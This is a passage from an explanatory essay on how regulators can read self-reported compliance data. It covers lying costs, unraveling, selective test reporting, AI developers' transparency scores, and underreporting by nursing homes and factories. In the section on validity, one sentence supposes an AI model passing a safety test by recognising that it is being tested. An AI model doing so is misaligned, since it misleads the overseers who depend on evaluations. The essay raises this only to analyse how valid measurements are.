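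In equilibrium, all plants above 0.25 tick "low risk". Nearly half the plants that tick it are lying, and the regulator learns much less than it would from a numerical scale with the same lying cost.

| "Low risk" is true above | Plants that claim it | Share of claims that are false | Variance removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | above 0.09 | 23% | 24% |
| 0.6 | above 0.25 | 47% | 56% |
| 0.9 | above 0.43 | 82% | 74% |

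Stricter definitions produce more false claims, but they also make the label more informative because fewer plants can afford to use it. A regulator that judged the form by the share of true answers would choose the most lenient definition, which is the least informative.

These figures hold only if everybody knows where the boundary is. When a developer rates its own risk as "low" without saying what would have made it "moderate", nobody can measure how far the rating is from the truth, so the lying cost is close to zero.

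### Adding a standard figure to free text

Many filings combine a standard figure with a written assessment. *Private Languages* (Bertomeu, 2026) models this with a sender who reports a number and chooses a qualitative label, such as an analyst's "buy" or "hold". The label is cheap talk. Changing the number is costly, but the cost depends on how far the number is from an internal score that only the sender sees, not on how far it is from the truth. Free-form text can convey more than a label, but it is also cheap talk if the company can slant it at no cost.

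Whether the combination is better than the label alone depends on how far apart the sender and reader are.

- With a small conflict of interest, the label alone is best for both sides, the combination is second and the number alone is worst. Cheap talk can already sort cases into narrow categories. Adding a number makes the higher category more attractive to a sender on the boundary, so the categories have to become wider to keep senders honest. The loss from wider categories is greater than the gain from the number.
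- With a moderate conflict, the categories are wide and the number adds a good deal within each of them. In Bertomeu's numerical example, both sides do better with the combination than with either part alone.
- With a large conflict, nobody can believe the label, so the combination conveys only what the number does.

The harm in the first case is slight. In Bertomeu's illustration, adding the number increases the loss by about 1%. So a regulator that doesn't know the size of the conflict risks less by asking for a number as well as text than by accepting text alone, which conveys nothing if the conflict is large.

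When a reported number is tied to an internal score, strict enforcement makes the company pass on the score's errors. Suppose the score equals true safety plus an error with the same variance. By Bertomeu's formulas, the reader's remaining uncertainty is 1% of the original variance when the reporting cost is 0.1, 28% when it is 1 and 48% when it is 10. When this cost is low, a company exaggerates more the safer it is, and the differences in exaggeration outweigh the score's errors. This effect requires a scale with no upper limit, so few real forms would show it in full. But it is a reason to ask how good a developer's thresholds are before demanding that its reports match them.

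Kartik's result also depends on penalties that grow with the size of the lie. Bertomeu cites work by Caskey (2026) on capped penalties, in which the low types can be the ones that pool. A company that faces the maximum fine for a moderate lie pays nothing extra for a large one, so the companies with the worst conduct have little reason to tell a smaller lie.

### Exposure without an audit

Even if no inspector reads a report, other people may discover that it is false. Different people can expose different false claims, and some take longer than others.

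| Source of exposure | Claims it can expose | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Users who test the product | What the released product does or refuses to do | Days or weeks |
| Insiders | Whether staff ran a test, what it found and what managers knew | At any time, if someone speaks |
| Leaked documents | Differences between internal and published figures | At any time, or never |
| Later incidents | Claims that a safeguard works or that a hazard is absent | Often years, or never |
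| Securities lawsuits | Specific false statements that cost investors money | Usually years |

Users can catch false claims quickly, but only about the finished product. They could soon contradict a developer that falsely claimed its chatbot refuses a certain kind of request. But they have no access to the version of Opus 5.5 without production safeguards, so they could not check Anthropic's refusal figures for it. They also can't test a model that a developer uses only internally.

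Insiders can expose false claims about what happened inside the company if enough of them know the facts. Many engineers would know whether OpenAI had cut its research cluster off from the internet. Perhaps only two or three people would know that a manager had changed a risk rating from "moderate" to "low", and they might honestly disagree about which was right. Leaks have the same limit, since a document can contradict a published figure but rarely a published opinion. Legal protection for whistleblowers also affects how often insiders speak.

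Incidents are a poor check on claims about rare disasters. Suppose a developer reports that the yearly chance of a serious accident is 1 in 1,000 when it knows the chance is 1 in 100. Even at the higher rate, the chance of no accident within five years is about 95%. An accident is about ten times as likely at the higher rate, but it could also happen to a developer that told the truth. Incidents are better at exposing false statements of fact, such as a claim that a safeguard was switched on, because investigators then look at the records.

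Securities liability applies only to companies with investors who can sue, and only to statements that matter to those investors. A false revenue figure qualifies more easily than a false description of a biological-weapons test. The threat of liability may grow as AI developers raise more money, though mainly for claims that affect the value of their shares.

Several weak sources together are more likely to expose a lie than any one of them alone. If users, insiders and incidents each had an independent 10% chance of exposing it, the combined chance would be 27%. In the $20 million example, the other losses needed for honesty would then fall from $199 million to about $73 million. In practice the sources are not independent, because an incident often prompts insiders to speak. Few false claims could be exposed by all three.

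A company bears some lying costs when it files a report, whether or not the lie is ever exposed. Kartik mentions the effort of falsifying information and people's dislike of lying. The effort depends on the claim. Employees would have to invent a large set of consistent records, or alter the real ones, to fake the results of Anthropic's 1,800 sandbox scenarios, whereas one employee can replace the word "moderate" with "low".

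### Vague wording

A company could try to avoid all these consequences by never writing anything precise enough to be false. *Deceptive Communication* reports an experiment in which senders preferred evading the truth to lying directly, especially when they could tell part of it. Harsher consequences for lying may therefore shift some deception into vague and partial statements instead of ending it.

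Readers can respond by giving vague statements little credit. Kartik extends his model to statements that cover a range, for senders who always want to look as good as possible. One natural way to set the lying cost is by the statement's most favourable reading, so that there is no cost if the truth lies anywhere in the range. A plant at 0.3 can then report "between 0.1 and 1" without a lying cost, but the regulator responds as if it had claimed exactly 0.1, the lowest value in the range. The plant would do at least as well by reporting 0.3, which also has no lying cost.

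That answer to the objection holds only if readers notice the vagueness and the company could have been precise. Many readers will not notice. Someone who takes "low risk" in its usual sense gives the company full credit for a claim it could never be punished for. And if an exact answer would reveal hazardous information, or if nobody knows how to measure the risk, careful developers will be vague too, so readers who assume the worst about every vague report will often be wrong.

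Vague wording may not avoid every cost either. Kartik's lying costs depend on a statement's literal meaning, and he leaves aside costs that depend on how readers understand it. A rule against misleading statements would add such costs, though a company could still dispute what a reasonable reader would have understood. A regulator can also ask for a number, which makes a vague reply easy to spot. Without such a rule or question, readers can identify the worst conduct that would still make the statement true and give the company credit for no more than that.

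## Silence and selective reporting

Readers can apply the same rule to a company that publishes nothing and assume the worst, because silence is compatible with the worst conduct. Any company with something better to show then has a reason to publish it.

### Unraveling

*A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure* (Wu, 2022) summarises a result that the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published in 1981. A seller who wants a buyer to think his product is good has to disclose everything he knows, because a rational buyer will assume the worst about whatever he leaves out.

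Suppose 100 chemical plants have safety scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100, with 20 plants at each score. Each plant's operator has a laboratory certificate that proves the plant's score, and can publish it or keep it private. Each operator wants the regulator's estimate of the plant's safety to be as high as possible.

| Plants still silent | Regulator's estimate of a silent plant | Plants that would do better by publishing |
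|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | Those at 80 and 100 |
| The 60 plants at 20, 40 and 60 | 40 | Those at 60 |
| The 40 plants at 20 and 40 | 30 | Those at 40 |
| The 20 plants at 20 | 20 | None |

At the end the regulator knows every plant's score, including those of the 20 plants that published nothing. Economists call this process unraveling. The plants don't have to go through the steps one at a time, because no other outcome is stable. If the plants in a silent group have different scores, the best one is above the group's average and gains by publishing.

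If unraveling always worked, disclosure laws would be unnecessary. It depends on four conditions:

- The evidence is verifiable, so a plant can hide its certificate but can't forge one.
- Publishing is free.
- The regulator knows that every plant has a certificate.
- The regulator is sceptical and draws the right conclusion from silence.

### Coarse evidence and costly disclosure

Without verifiable evidence, a plant whose true score is 20 can claim 100, and it has reason to be honest only if lying would harm it or it shares the recipient's interests. But evidence is often partly verifiable. In Wu's example, a firm has one job in finance and one in accounting. Half the applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants. All prefer the finance job. The analysts and accountants hold the same degree, which proves that they are skilled but not which skill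 they have. The firm gains 1 from putting a skilled worker in the right job and loses 2 from any other hire.

The firm makes no offer to an applicant who shows only the degree, because either job would be the wrong one half the time. It also makes no offer to one who only asks for a particular job, because he may be unskilled. An applicant who does both may get an offer. In the best equilibrium, the firm always hires graduates who ask for accounting and hires half of those who ask for finance. The finance job is worth twice as much to an applicant, so the two requests are equally attractive. Analysts ask for finance, accountants ask for each job half the time, and the firm rejects everyone without a degree.

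Unraveling therefore applies only to facts that a developer can prove. If a developer can prove that it tested a model but not that it judged the results fairly, its silence about testing would be suspicious, but its judgment of the results would still be cheap talk.

Publishing can also be costly, for instance because it helps competitors, and Robert Verrecchia added such a cost to the theory in 1983. Suppose a plant's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and publishing costs the plant as much as a drop of 0.1 in the regulator's estimate of its safety. If all plants below some level t stay silent, the regulator estimates their safety at t/2. A plant at t does equally well by publishing or staying silent when t − 0.1 = t/2, so t is 0.2. The silent range is twice the cost, so half the plants stay silent at a cost of 0.25, and none publish at 0.5.

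### Senders who may have no evidence

Silence is also harder to interpret if some companies have no evidence to publish. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026), a study of strategic communication between AI agents, cites a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye for this point.

Suppose again that safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, but each plant has only a 50% chance of holding a certificate, whatever its safety. Publishing is free, and a plant cannot prove that it lacks a certificate.

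1. Plants that have a certificate and score below some level t hide it. They make up t/2 of all plants, and their average safety is t/2.
2. The half without certificates are also silent, and their average safety is 0.5.
3. The regulator's estimate of a silent plant is the average over both groups, which comes to (1 + t²) / (2 + 2t).
4. A plant exactly at t must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so this estimate must equal t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, and t is about 0.41.

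Plants below 0.41 therefore stay silent even when they have evidence. About 71% of all plants publish nothing, and the regulator treats each of them as if it were at 0.41. This greatly benefits a plant at 0.05 but hurts a plant at 0.9 that has no certificate.

| Plants that have evidence | Those with evidence stay silent below | Share of all plants that are silent | Share of silent plants that are hiding something |
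|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

Even if only one plant in a hundred lacks a certificate, ten in a hundred stay silent. Nine of those ten have a certificate but withhold it, because the regulator can't tell them apart from the one that has none. A regulator could eliminate most of this silence by finding out which plants have certificates, without seeing the certificates themselves.

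### Readers who don't suspect silence

Unraveling also fails if readers think too well of silent companies. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game in which one participant chose whether to disclose private information to another, who then acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. Senders' stated expectations of what receivers would do were accurate on average, and senders withheld more when they expected to gain more from silence.

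Suppose we change the plant example so that every plant has a certificate and can publish it for free, but half the readers are trusting and assume that a silent plant is average, at 0.5. The other half reason correctly. Plants that care about their average reputation among readers then stay silent if they are below 1/3. Trusting readers put these silent plants at 0.5, but their true average is 0.17. If only a quarter of readers are trusting, plants stay silent only below 0.2.

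The finding about feedback is discouraging for compliance reports, because a laboratory participant can learn within minutes what a silent sender was hiding, but someone who reads a company's yearly report may never learn what it left out. A column on VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers interpret silence. For example, a regulator could print "declined to answer" beside a company's name instead of leaving the company off the list.

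Readers have to suspect an omission and also know what it is likely to mean. Mahmud and colleagues give the example of an insurance claim in which the claimant's AI agent reports a lab test but leaves out risk factors. The insurer's agent notices the omission but wrongly associates it with more severe complaints and assesses the claim too favourably.

### What a duty to file changes

If the law requires every company to file a report, a company that files nothing is breaking the law, and readers don't have to guess what its silence means. But companies can still choose what to include. A company can leave out a result for any of the reasons above, and readers then have to guess why it is missing, as they would with a missing report if filing were voluntary.

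The duty to file also makes the existence of a report uninformative. In Dye's example, a plant that publishes its certificate shows that it had one and that it scored at least 0.41. If every plant must file something, and a general description of its safety policy is enough, a filing shows neither.

A duty to publish test results can discourage testing. In Dye's example, a plant that doesn't yet know its safety can expect an average estimate of about 0.59 if it gets a certificate, because it can hide a bad score. Without one it gets 0.41, so it has a good reason to test. If it must publish any result it gets, its expected estimate is 0.5 with a test and also 0.5 without one, because the regulator knows that untested plants are hiding nothing. Even a small testing fee would then make the plant prefer not to test. Requiring plants to test as well as publish solves this. The problem is probably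 smaller for companies that need test results to improve their own products.

### Publishing one pass out of four

A company required to test its product and file a report may still be able to choose which test to report. Suppose a bad product passes a safety test 60% of the time and a good product passes 95% of the time. If the company runs one test and publishes the result, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or 1.58, which raises a reader's belief that the product is good from 70% to 79%.

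Suppose the company runs four independent tests and publishes one pass if it gets any. A good product almost always yields at least one pass. A bad product fails all four with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so it yields at least one pass 97.4% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.03, and the published pass raises belief that the product is good from 70% to only 70.5%. The company hasn't lied and the test is as good as before, but a reader who thinks there was only one test will still raise their belief to 79%.

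Selection like this is cheap. A company that tests a bad product until it passes needs fewer than two tests on average.

A full list of the tests restores the lost information and adds more, because the reader now has four results.

| Passes out of four | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the product is good, starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.28 | 94% |
| 3 | 0.50 | 54% |
| 2 | 0.04 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.003 | Under 1% |

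Three passes out of four is evidence against the product here, since a good one would usually pass all four. In principle, unraveling works again as long as readers know how many tests the company ran. If they know it ran four and it publishes only one pass, they are likely to conclude that it failed the other three, so a company with four passes will publish them all.

Advance registration does this by making the company name its tests before it runs them. If the company registers a single test, a pass has the original likelihood ratio of 1.58 and a fail lowers belief from 70% to 23%. If no result appears, readers can treat the test as failed. The registration has to fix the pass mark and the number of attempts, or the company can choose them afterwards. The company also has to register before any private trial run. Otherwise it can try four tests in private and register the one it expects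 to pass.

A company can leave tests off a list it compiles afterwards. But the staff who ran a missing test could expose the omission, so a false list is riskier for the company than a generous risk rating. The ratio of 6.28 also assumes that the tests are independent, and four passes on tests that share a flaw may be little more informative than one.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

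AI developers' disclosures show several of these problems together. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclosed about their flagship foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. The index has 100 one-point indicators, on subjects from training data to usage policies. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Most of the indicators and some of the companies had changed, so the averages are not directly comparable, but seven of the nine companies scored in both years scored lower in 2025.

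Under unraveling, IBM's score of 95 should have led its competitors to disclose more too. A lack of evidence can't explain much of their silence. OpenAI, for example, named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named nobody in 2025, and it certainly knows who its provider is. The companies mostly cited the drawbacks of disclosure. Google argued that figures on computing power could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. Anthropic gave the same sentence about protecting proprietary information for 27 indicators. Some of these may well be sensitive, but readers can't tell which, because the excuse is identical for all of them. IBM disclosed every item about training data, computing and other inputs, so the drawbacks don't deter every company, though IBM may have less to lose to competitors.

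Companies may also disclose more when their readers demand it. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of a model's risks when they build products with it. The scores fit this explanation, but four companies are too few to settle the question.

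The companies also reported selectively. Twelve of the 13 disclosed evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four published risk evaluations at release, and three published evidence that their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help to sell a model, while reporting risks could lead to lawsuits. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Such overlap can make a model look more capable than it is. Since none of the 13 adequately disclosed it, a reader can't use the omission to tell the companies apart.

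The index team asked 23 companies to report on themselves. Seven agreed, down from 14 the year before. One company declined because its staff were too busy. Another thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses, though the three highest scorers all do. The team then used public information to write reports for six of the companies that had not agreed. Those six averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for the seven that wrote their own reports.

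Part of this gap comes from who wrote the reports. A company can disclose facts in its own report that no outsider could have found. On 59% of the indicators about training data, computing and other inputs, the only companies that scored had prepared their own reports. The team's searches could also miss public information. An AI agent the team built found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company. The team added these findings to its reports, but it and the agent may both have missed more.

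The companies that didn't write reports also seem to be less open in general. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something public, such as model weights or terms of use. Writing a report should make little difference to these scores, yet the companies that wrote one averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5. Still, refusing to write a report is only weak evidence that a particular company is less open. Anthropic didn't write one, but it worked with the team on corrections and outscored four of the seven companies that wrote reports.

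The indicators mostly measure whether a company publishes something, regardless of what it shows, so none of this establishes that the six companies had worse safety practices. IBM earned its point for risk evaluation by publishing safety scores between 0.81 and 0.87, and it would have earned it with scores of 0.3. For some items, a company could earn the point by stating that it lacked the information and naming the supplier that had it.

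A few indicators come closer to measuring conduct, such as whether a company discloses a whistleblower protection policy. A company scores zero if it has no policy or keeps its policy private. A zero is stronger evidence that no policy exists if someone asked the company about it. Suppose that half of the companies with a policy would publish it unprompted and 90% would disclose it if asked. A reader who starts out 70% confident that a company has a policy should then be 54% confident if the company hasn't published one unprompted, and 19% confident if it was asked and didn't disclose one. By that reasoning, a zero is stronger evidence against a company that wrote its own report. Google acknowledged in its report that it did not disclose information on 30 of the indicators, so readers know that those omissions were deliberate. Midjourney neither wrote a report nor responded to its initial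 scores, so some of its zeros may mean only that nobody found the right page.

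## Whether the reported figure measures the conduct

A company that publishes every test it ran can still mislead readers if the tests measure the wrong thing or the figures are inaccurate. Validity is the degree to which a reported figure supports the conclusion readers draw from it about conduct. Researchers can check validity by comparing reports with records that the filer doesn't control, as they have done for American nursing homes and for factories that release toxic chemicals.

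### From a concept to a number

In 2001, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier divided the path from an idea to a number into four levels. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models as judges, summarises this scheme. For nursing homes, the levels might be:

1. The background concept is everything people might mean by "safe care".
2. The systematised concept is one definition of it, such as "residents don't suffer serious injuries that the home could have prevented".
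3. The indicator is something countable, such as the share of long-stay residents who have a fall with major injury, according to the home's own records.
4. The score is the result for a particular home. The national average was 3.4% in the year to June 2023.

Each step can introduce errors. This definition leaves out poor food and loneliness, the indicator includes falls that nobody could have prevented, and the score depends on whether staff record the falls.

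In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) distinguish a construct, an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, from its operationalisation, the procedure that turns it into a number. They argue that disputes over what a construct means are disputes about values, even when people argue about formulas. One of their examples is COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, so the figure depends on whom the police arrest as well as on who commits crimes.

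### Kinds of validity

Long, Stretesky and colleagues (2023) report in *Validity and Self-Reported Data* that Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives attached to the word "validity". Content, criterion and construct validity are the most useful for judging compliance reports.

A figure has content validity if it covers every relevant part of the concept it measures. Nursing homes must have a registered nurse present for eight hours a day. But according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds CMS Staffing Data Use Falls Short* (2025), a medical association's summary of a government review, the federal regulator flagged only homes that reported no registered-nurse hours. A home with a registered nurse for one hour a day would break the rule without being flagged.

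A figure has criterion validity if it predicts an outcome that is observed separately. Staffing figures have some, because KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’* notes that many studies have found more health-code violations at nursing homes with fewer staff. A factory safety certificate would have none if certified factories had as many accidents as uncertified ones.

Construct validity is broader. It means that a figure relates to other facts as a measure of the concept should. If published fall rates measure safety, homes with low rates should also do well in inspections (convergent validity), and a home shouldn't be able to lower its rate by keeping worse records (discriminant validity). An AI safety test would lack discriminant validity if a model could pass by recognising that it was being tested.

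Reliability means that measuring the same conduct again gives about the same result. If two nurses assess the same resident and record different numbers of falls, the figure is unreliable. But a reliable figure can still be invalid. If a home leaves out every fall at night, its figures will be consistent but too low.

### Random error and strategic distortion

Long and colleagues use "misreporting" for any inaccuracy in self-reported data, whether it comes from fraud or a typing mistake. Intentional and unintentional errors can affect readers differently, so it helps to separate them:

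reported figure = true conduct + random error + strategic distortion

Random errors fall on both sides of the truth, so the average of many measurements of a person's height with an accurate ruler gets close to the true height. Strategic distortion doesn't average out. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by more. The average of a million profiles would still be too high, and subtracting the same amount from every reported height would still overstate men's heights relative to women's.

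Whether distorted reports can still be compared depends on how the distortion varies with conduct. Suppose four nursing homes have true rates of 4, 6, 8 and 10 serious falls per 100 residents. The table shows what they report if each leaves out one fall, and what they report if each leaves out some multiple of its falls above 4.

| Home | True rate | Each leaves out 1 | Each leaves out half the excess over 4 | Each leaves out all the excess | Each leaves out 1.25 times the excess |
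|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| D | 10 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2.5 |

A constant distortion makes every home look safer but keeps the ranking and the gaps between homes. A family would still choose correctly, but a regulator that investigates every home above 3.5 would miss home A. If the distortion grows with the number of falls, the gaps shrink, then disappear, and finally reverse, so that in the last column the most dangerous home has the best figure.

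Smaller gaps also make random error more harmful. Suppose each report contains a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A reader comparing homes A and B will rank them wrongly 8% of the time if each home leaves out one fall, but 24% of the time if each leaves out half the excess.

### Serious falls in nursing homes

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare insurance programme for older Americans, publishes quality figures and star ratings from one to five for nursing homes. Some of the figures come from assessments that the homes' own staff complete. When a resident goes to hospital, the home must file an assessment that includes any fall with major injury. The hospital separately sends Medicare a claim for payment, with codes for the injury and its cause. Researchers can therefore use hospital claims to find falls that the home should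 have reported.

UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website* describes a cautious count of falls by Prachi Sanghavi of the University of Chicago. She included a fall only if the resident went from the nursing home to hospital and later returned to the same home, so the staff probably knew about the injury. The homes had reported 57.5% of the 150,828 falls she found.

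Sanghavi and Chen's *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (2023) examines how reporting varied among 13,179 nursing homes from 2011 to 2017. The homes reported 60.0% of 98,669 serious falls among long-stay residents, but the share ranged from nearly all at some homes to very little at others.

| | Homes that reported under 50% of falls | Homes that reported at least 80% |
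|---|---|---|
| Number of homes | 3,928 | 3,813 |
| Share of falls reported | 33.0% | 94.3% |
| Hospital stays for falls, per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Published fall rate | 2.63% | 3.71% |
| Stars for quality | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Stars from inspections | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Stars for staffing | 2.98 | 3.21 |

Residents in the two groups of homes went to hospital after falls at nearly the same rate, but the published fall rate was 29% lower for the homes that reported least. Those homes also had more stars for quality but fewer for inspections and staffing. The differences are small, but they are in the wrong direction for a valid measure of quality.

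The homes that reported the largest share of their falls were more often rural and had more White residents and slightly more nurse time. For severe pressure ulcers, or bedsores, homes reported 67.7% of cases, but the racial pattern reversed. States whose homes reported more of their falls tended to report fewer of their ulcers. Sanghavi and Chen point out that falls are more common among White residents and ulcers among Black residents, and that homes report an event more accurately when it is more common there. These patterns don't fit well with the idea that some homes are honest about everything. A reader who has confirmed a home's fall reports still knows little about its ulcer reports.

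More recent data show the same problem. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, from the US Department of Health and Human Services' Office of Inspector General, found that homes did not report 18,369 of the 42,236 falls that put residents in hospital in the year to June 2023. The office's earlier review, *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023), found that home health agencies had not reported 55% of such falls.

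These figures let us calculate a likelihood ratio from real reports. Suppose a resident goes to hospital and the home's assessment lists no serious fall. If homes never invent falls, the probability of such an assessment is 100% when there was no fall and 43% when there was one, which gives a ratio of 2.3 in favour of no fall. The last column assumes the reader put the chance of a fall at 10% before reading the assessment.

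| Group | Falls left out | Likelihood ratio of "no fall" | Chance of a fall after "no fall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Dakota | 21% | 4.8 | 2.3% |
| Long-stay residents | 27% | 3.7 | 2.9% |
| Government-owned homes | 33% | 3.0 | 3.5% |
| Nonprofit homes | 39% | 2.6 | 4.2% |
| All homes | 43% | 2.3 | 4.6% |
| For-profit homes | 45% | 2.2 | 4.8% |
| Short-stay residents | 54% | 1.9 | 5.7% |
| Washington, DC | 64% | 1.6 | 6.6% |

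The fall measure used in the star rating covers only long-stay residents, so the headline figure of 43% overstates the share of falls missing from it.

The HHS Office of Inspector General found that nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates had failed to report almost two-thirds of their falls, while those with the highest rates had failed to report about a third. It concluded that underreporting probably explained the low rates. One five-star home in New York had reported only 3 of 13 falls and had a published rate of 1.3%.

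If homes with low published fall rates leave out a larger share of their falls, that is a good reason to distrust a low rate, but it doesn't prove that more dangerous homes leave out a larger share. Suppose two homes of the same size each have ten falls, and one reports nine while the other reports three. The second has the lower published rate and the larger share of missing falls, even though it had no more falls than the first. Underreporting alone moves homes toward the low end of any ranking by published rate.

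Sanghavi and Chen also ranked homes by hospital claims, which avoids this problem. The third of homes with the fewest falls reported 62.2% of them and the third with the most reported 67.9%, so homes with more falls did not leave out a larger share. They did leave out more falls per 100 residents, about 0.7 compared with about 0.2, because they had about four times as many. This narrowed the gap between the published rates, but the third with the fewest falls still had the lower rate, 2.44% compared with 4.08%. Published fall rates therefore contain some information about large groups of homes. They are much less useful to a family comparing two homes, because one home may report 33% of its falls and the other 94%.

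None of these studies established why homes left out falls. The homes had a motive, since a reported fall can lower their star rating, and for-profit homes left out more than government-owned ones. But falls can also go unreported without any intent to deceive, because a busy nurse is more likely to forget a fall than to invent one. CMS accepted the inspector general's recommendations and is developing a fall measure that also uses hospital claims.

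### Staffing figures and payroll records

Until April 2018, CMS rated nursing homes' staffing using the homes' own unverified figures for the two weeks before an inspection. It then switched to payroll records for every day of the year. KFF Health News compared the two for more than 14,000 homes and found that seven in ten had lower staffing on the payroll records. The average decrease was 12%. McKnight's *Staggering 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* reports that Harvard and Vanderbilt researchers studied 15,399 homes and also found that 70% had given higher figures under the old system, with the largest discrepancy at for-profit homes.

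CMS discouraged the comparison because the two methods covered different periods and counted hours differently. A nursing-home trade group likened it to mixing Fahrenheit and Celsius. Payroll records can also omit salaried nurses' hours above 40 a week, so they may understate those nurses' work. The researchers replied that four out of five nursing-home employees are paid hourly. An older comparison did not use payroll records. According to McKnight's, the Center for Public Integrity compared homes' published figures for registered nurses with the cost reports the homes had filed with Medicare, and found that a quarter of homes had published at least double the level in their cost reports.

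Part of the decrease probably came from real changes in staffing. Homes could often guess when an inspection was due and bring in more staff. In Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019), David Grabowski, one of the researchers, explains that in the payroll data, staffing rises around inspections and returns to normal after the inspectors leave. So a home could have reported its hours truthfully and still given a misleading picture of the rest of the year.

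The daily records also showed differences that a two-week average had hidden. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found that registered-nurse staffing was 38% lower at weekends. About 20% of homes had at least one weekend day in a quarter with no registered nurse.

Many homes kept their star rating even though their staffing figures dropped, because CMS awards stars by comparing homes with one another. If every home had exaggerated by 12%, correcting the figures would have left the ranking unchanged, just as it would be if every home left one fall out of its report. The stars could still have been misleading about whether a home had enough staff.

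Payroll records contain errors too. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CMS's Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* (2026) estimates that homes lacked proper support for 5% of the registered-nurse hours they reported for March 2024, spread across 42% of the nurses. According to LeadingAge, an association of care providers, some homes reported hours that nobody worked and others left out hours that nurses worked. These errors partly cancel out in a total, but they can still make an individual home's figure wrong.

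### The Toxics Release Inventory

Factories are harder to check than nursing homes because often nobody has measured what they release. A 1986 law created the Toxics Release Inventory, in which American industrial facilities report how many pounds of listed chemicals they release each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) doesn't require most facilities to measure their emissions. According to the news organisation ProPublica, many estimate them using formulas for the average amount a process releases. The EPA's inspector general concluded in 2006 that these formulas had significantly underestimated pollution from several industries.

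Large errors can also make a company look worse than it is. Boeing's factory in Portland reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 in 2017. It had started counting all the chromium-containing materials it bought, including those that ended up on aircraft or in its pollution filters. When EPA staff asked about the figures, the factory said they were accurate. Boeing admitted the mistake only after ProPublica investigated.

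ProPublica then contacted the 200 facilities that appeared to create the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% said their reports contained errors. This is a poor estimate of the error rate for all facilities, because those that overstated their figures were more likely to be among the 200, and a company has more reason to correct a figure that makes it look bad. ProPublica also found a problem of content validity, because the inventory's form combines hexavalent chromium, which causes cancer, with a form of chromium that doesn't.

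*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared facilities' emissions reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors. Facilities had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always record similar drops in the concentration of the same chemicals. This casts doubt on the reports but doesn't prove deception, because monitors also pick up pollution from other sources and the wind affects how much reaches them.

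Their second test used Benford's law, which describes how often each first digit appears in many collections of numbers that span several orders of magnitude. The share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

In data that follow Benford's law, about 30.1% of numbers begin with 1, 17.6% with 2 and 12.5% with 3, falling to 4.6% with 9. For example, a quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate must double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer with 1 as its first digit than with 9. People who invent numbers may not reproduce this pattern.

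Some honest data don't follow Benford's law, so de Marchi and Hamilton first looked at the monitored concentrations of each chemical. When higher first digits were steadily less common there, they expected the same in the plants' reports. The reports for lead and nitric acid didn't follow the expected pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton concluded that plants were not giving accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

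In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014), Zahran, Iverson and colleagues used Benford's law to study how a 2001 EPA rule on lead affected the accuracy of companies' emissions reports. They found that the reports became significantly more accurate, even though the rule required more pollution control, and audits and expected penalties for misreporting had apparently decreased. If companies had been weighing only fines against the gains from lying, their reports should have become less accurate. Zahran and colleagues suggest that companies invested in better systems to meet the rule's requirements, and that the public had become more aware of the dangers of lead. If the new systems explain the improvement, some of the earlier inaccuracy was probably due to poor measurement rather than deceit.

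*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) tested the total releases reported by 7,684 facilities in areas with a history of declared flood disasters. The shares of first digits differed from those Benford's law predicts by about a third of a percentage point on average, which counts as close conformity. The paper concluded that the data showed no sign of widespread errors or manipulation. But it tested each facility's total for all chemicals, and a false figure for a few pounds of lead would barely change a total of thousands of pounds, so the result is compatible with the earlier findings about lead and nitric acid.

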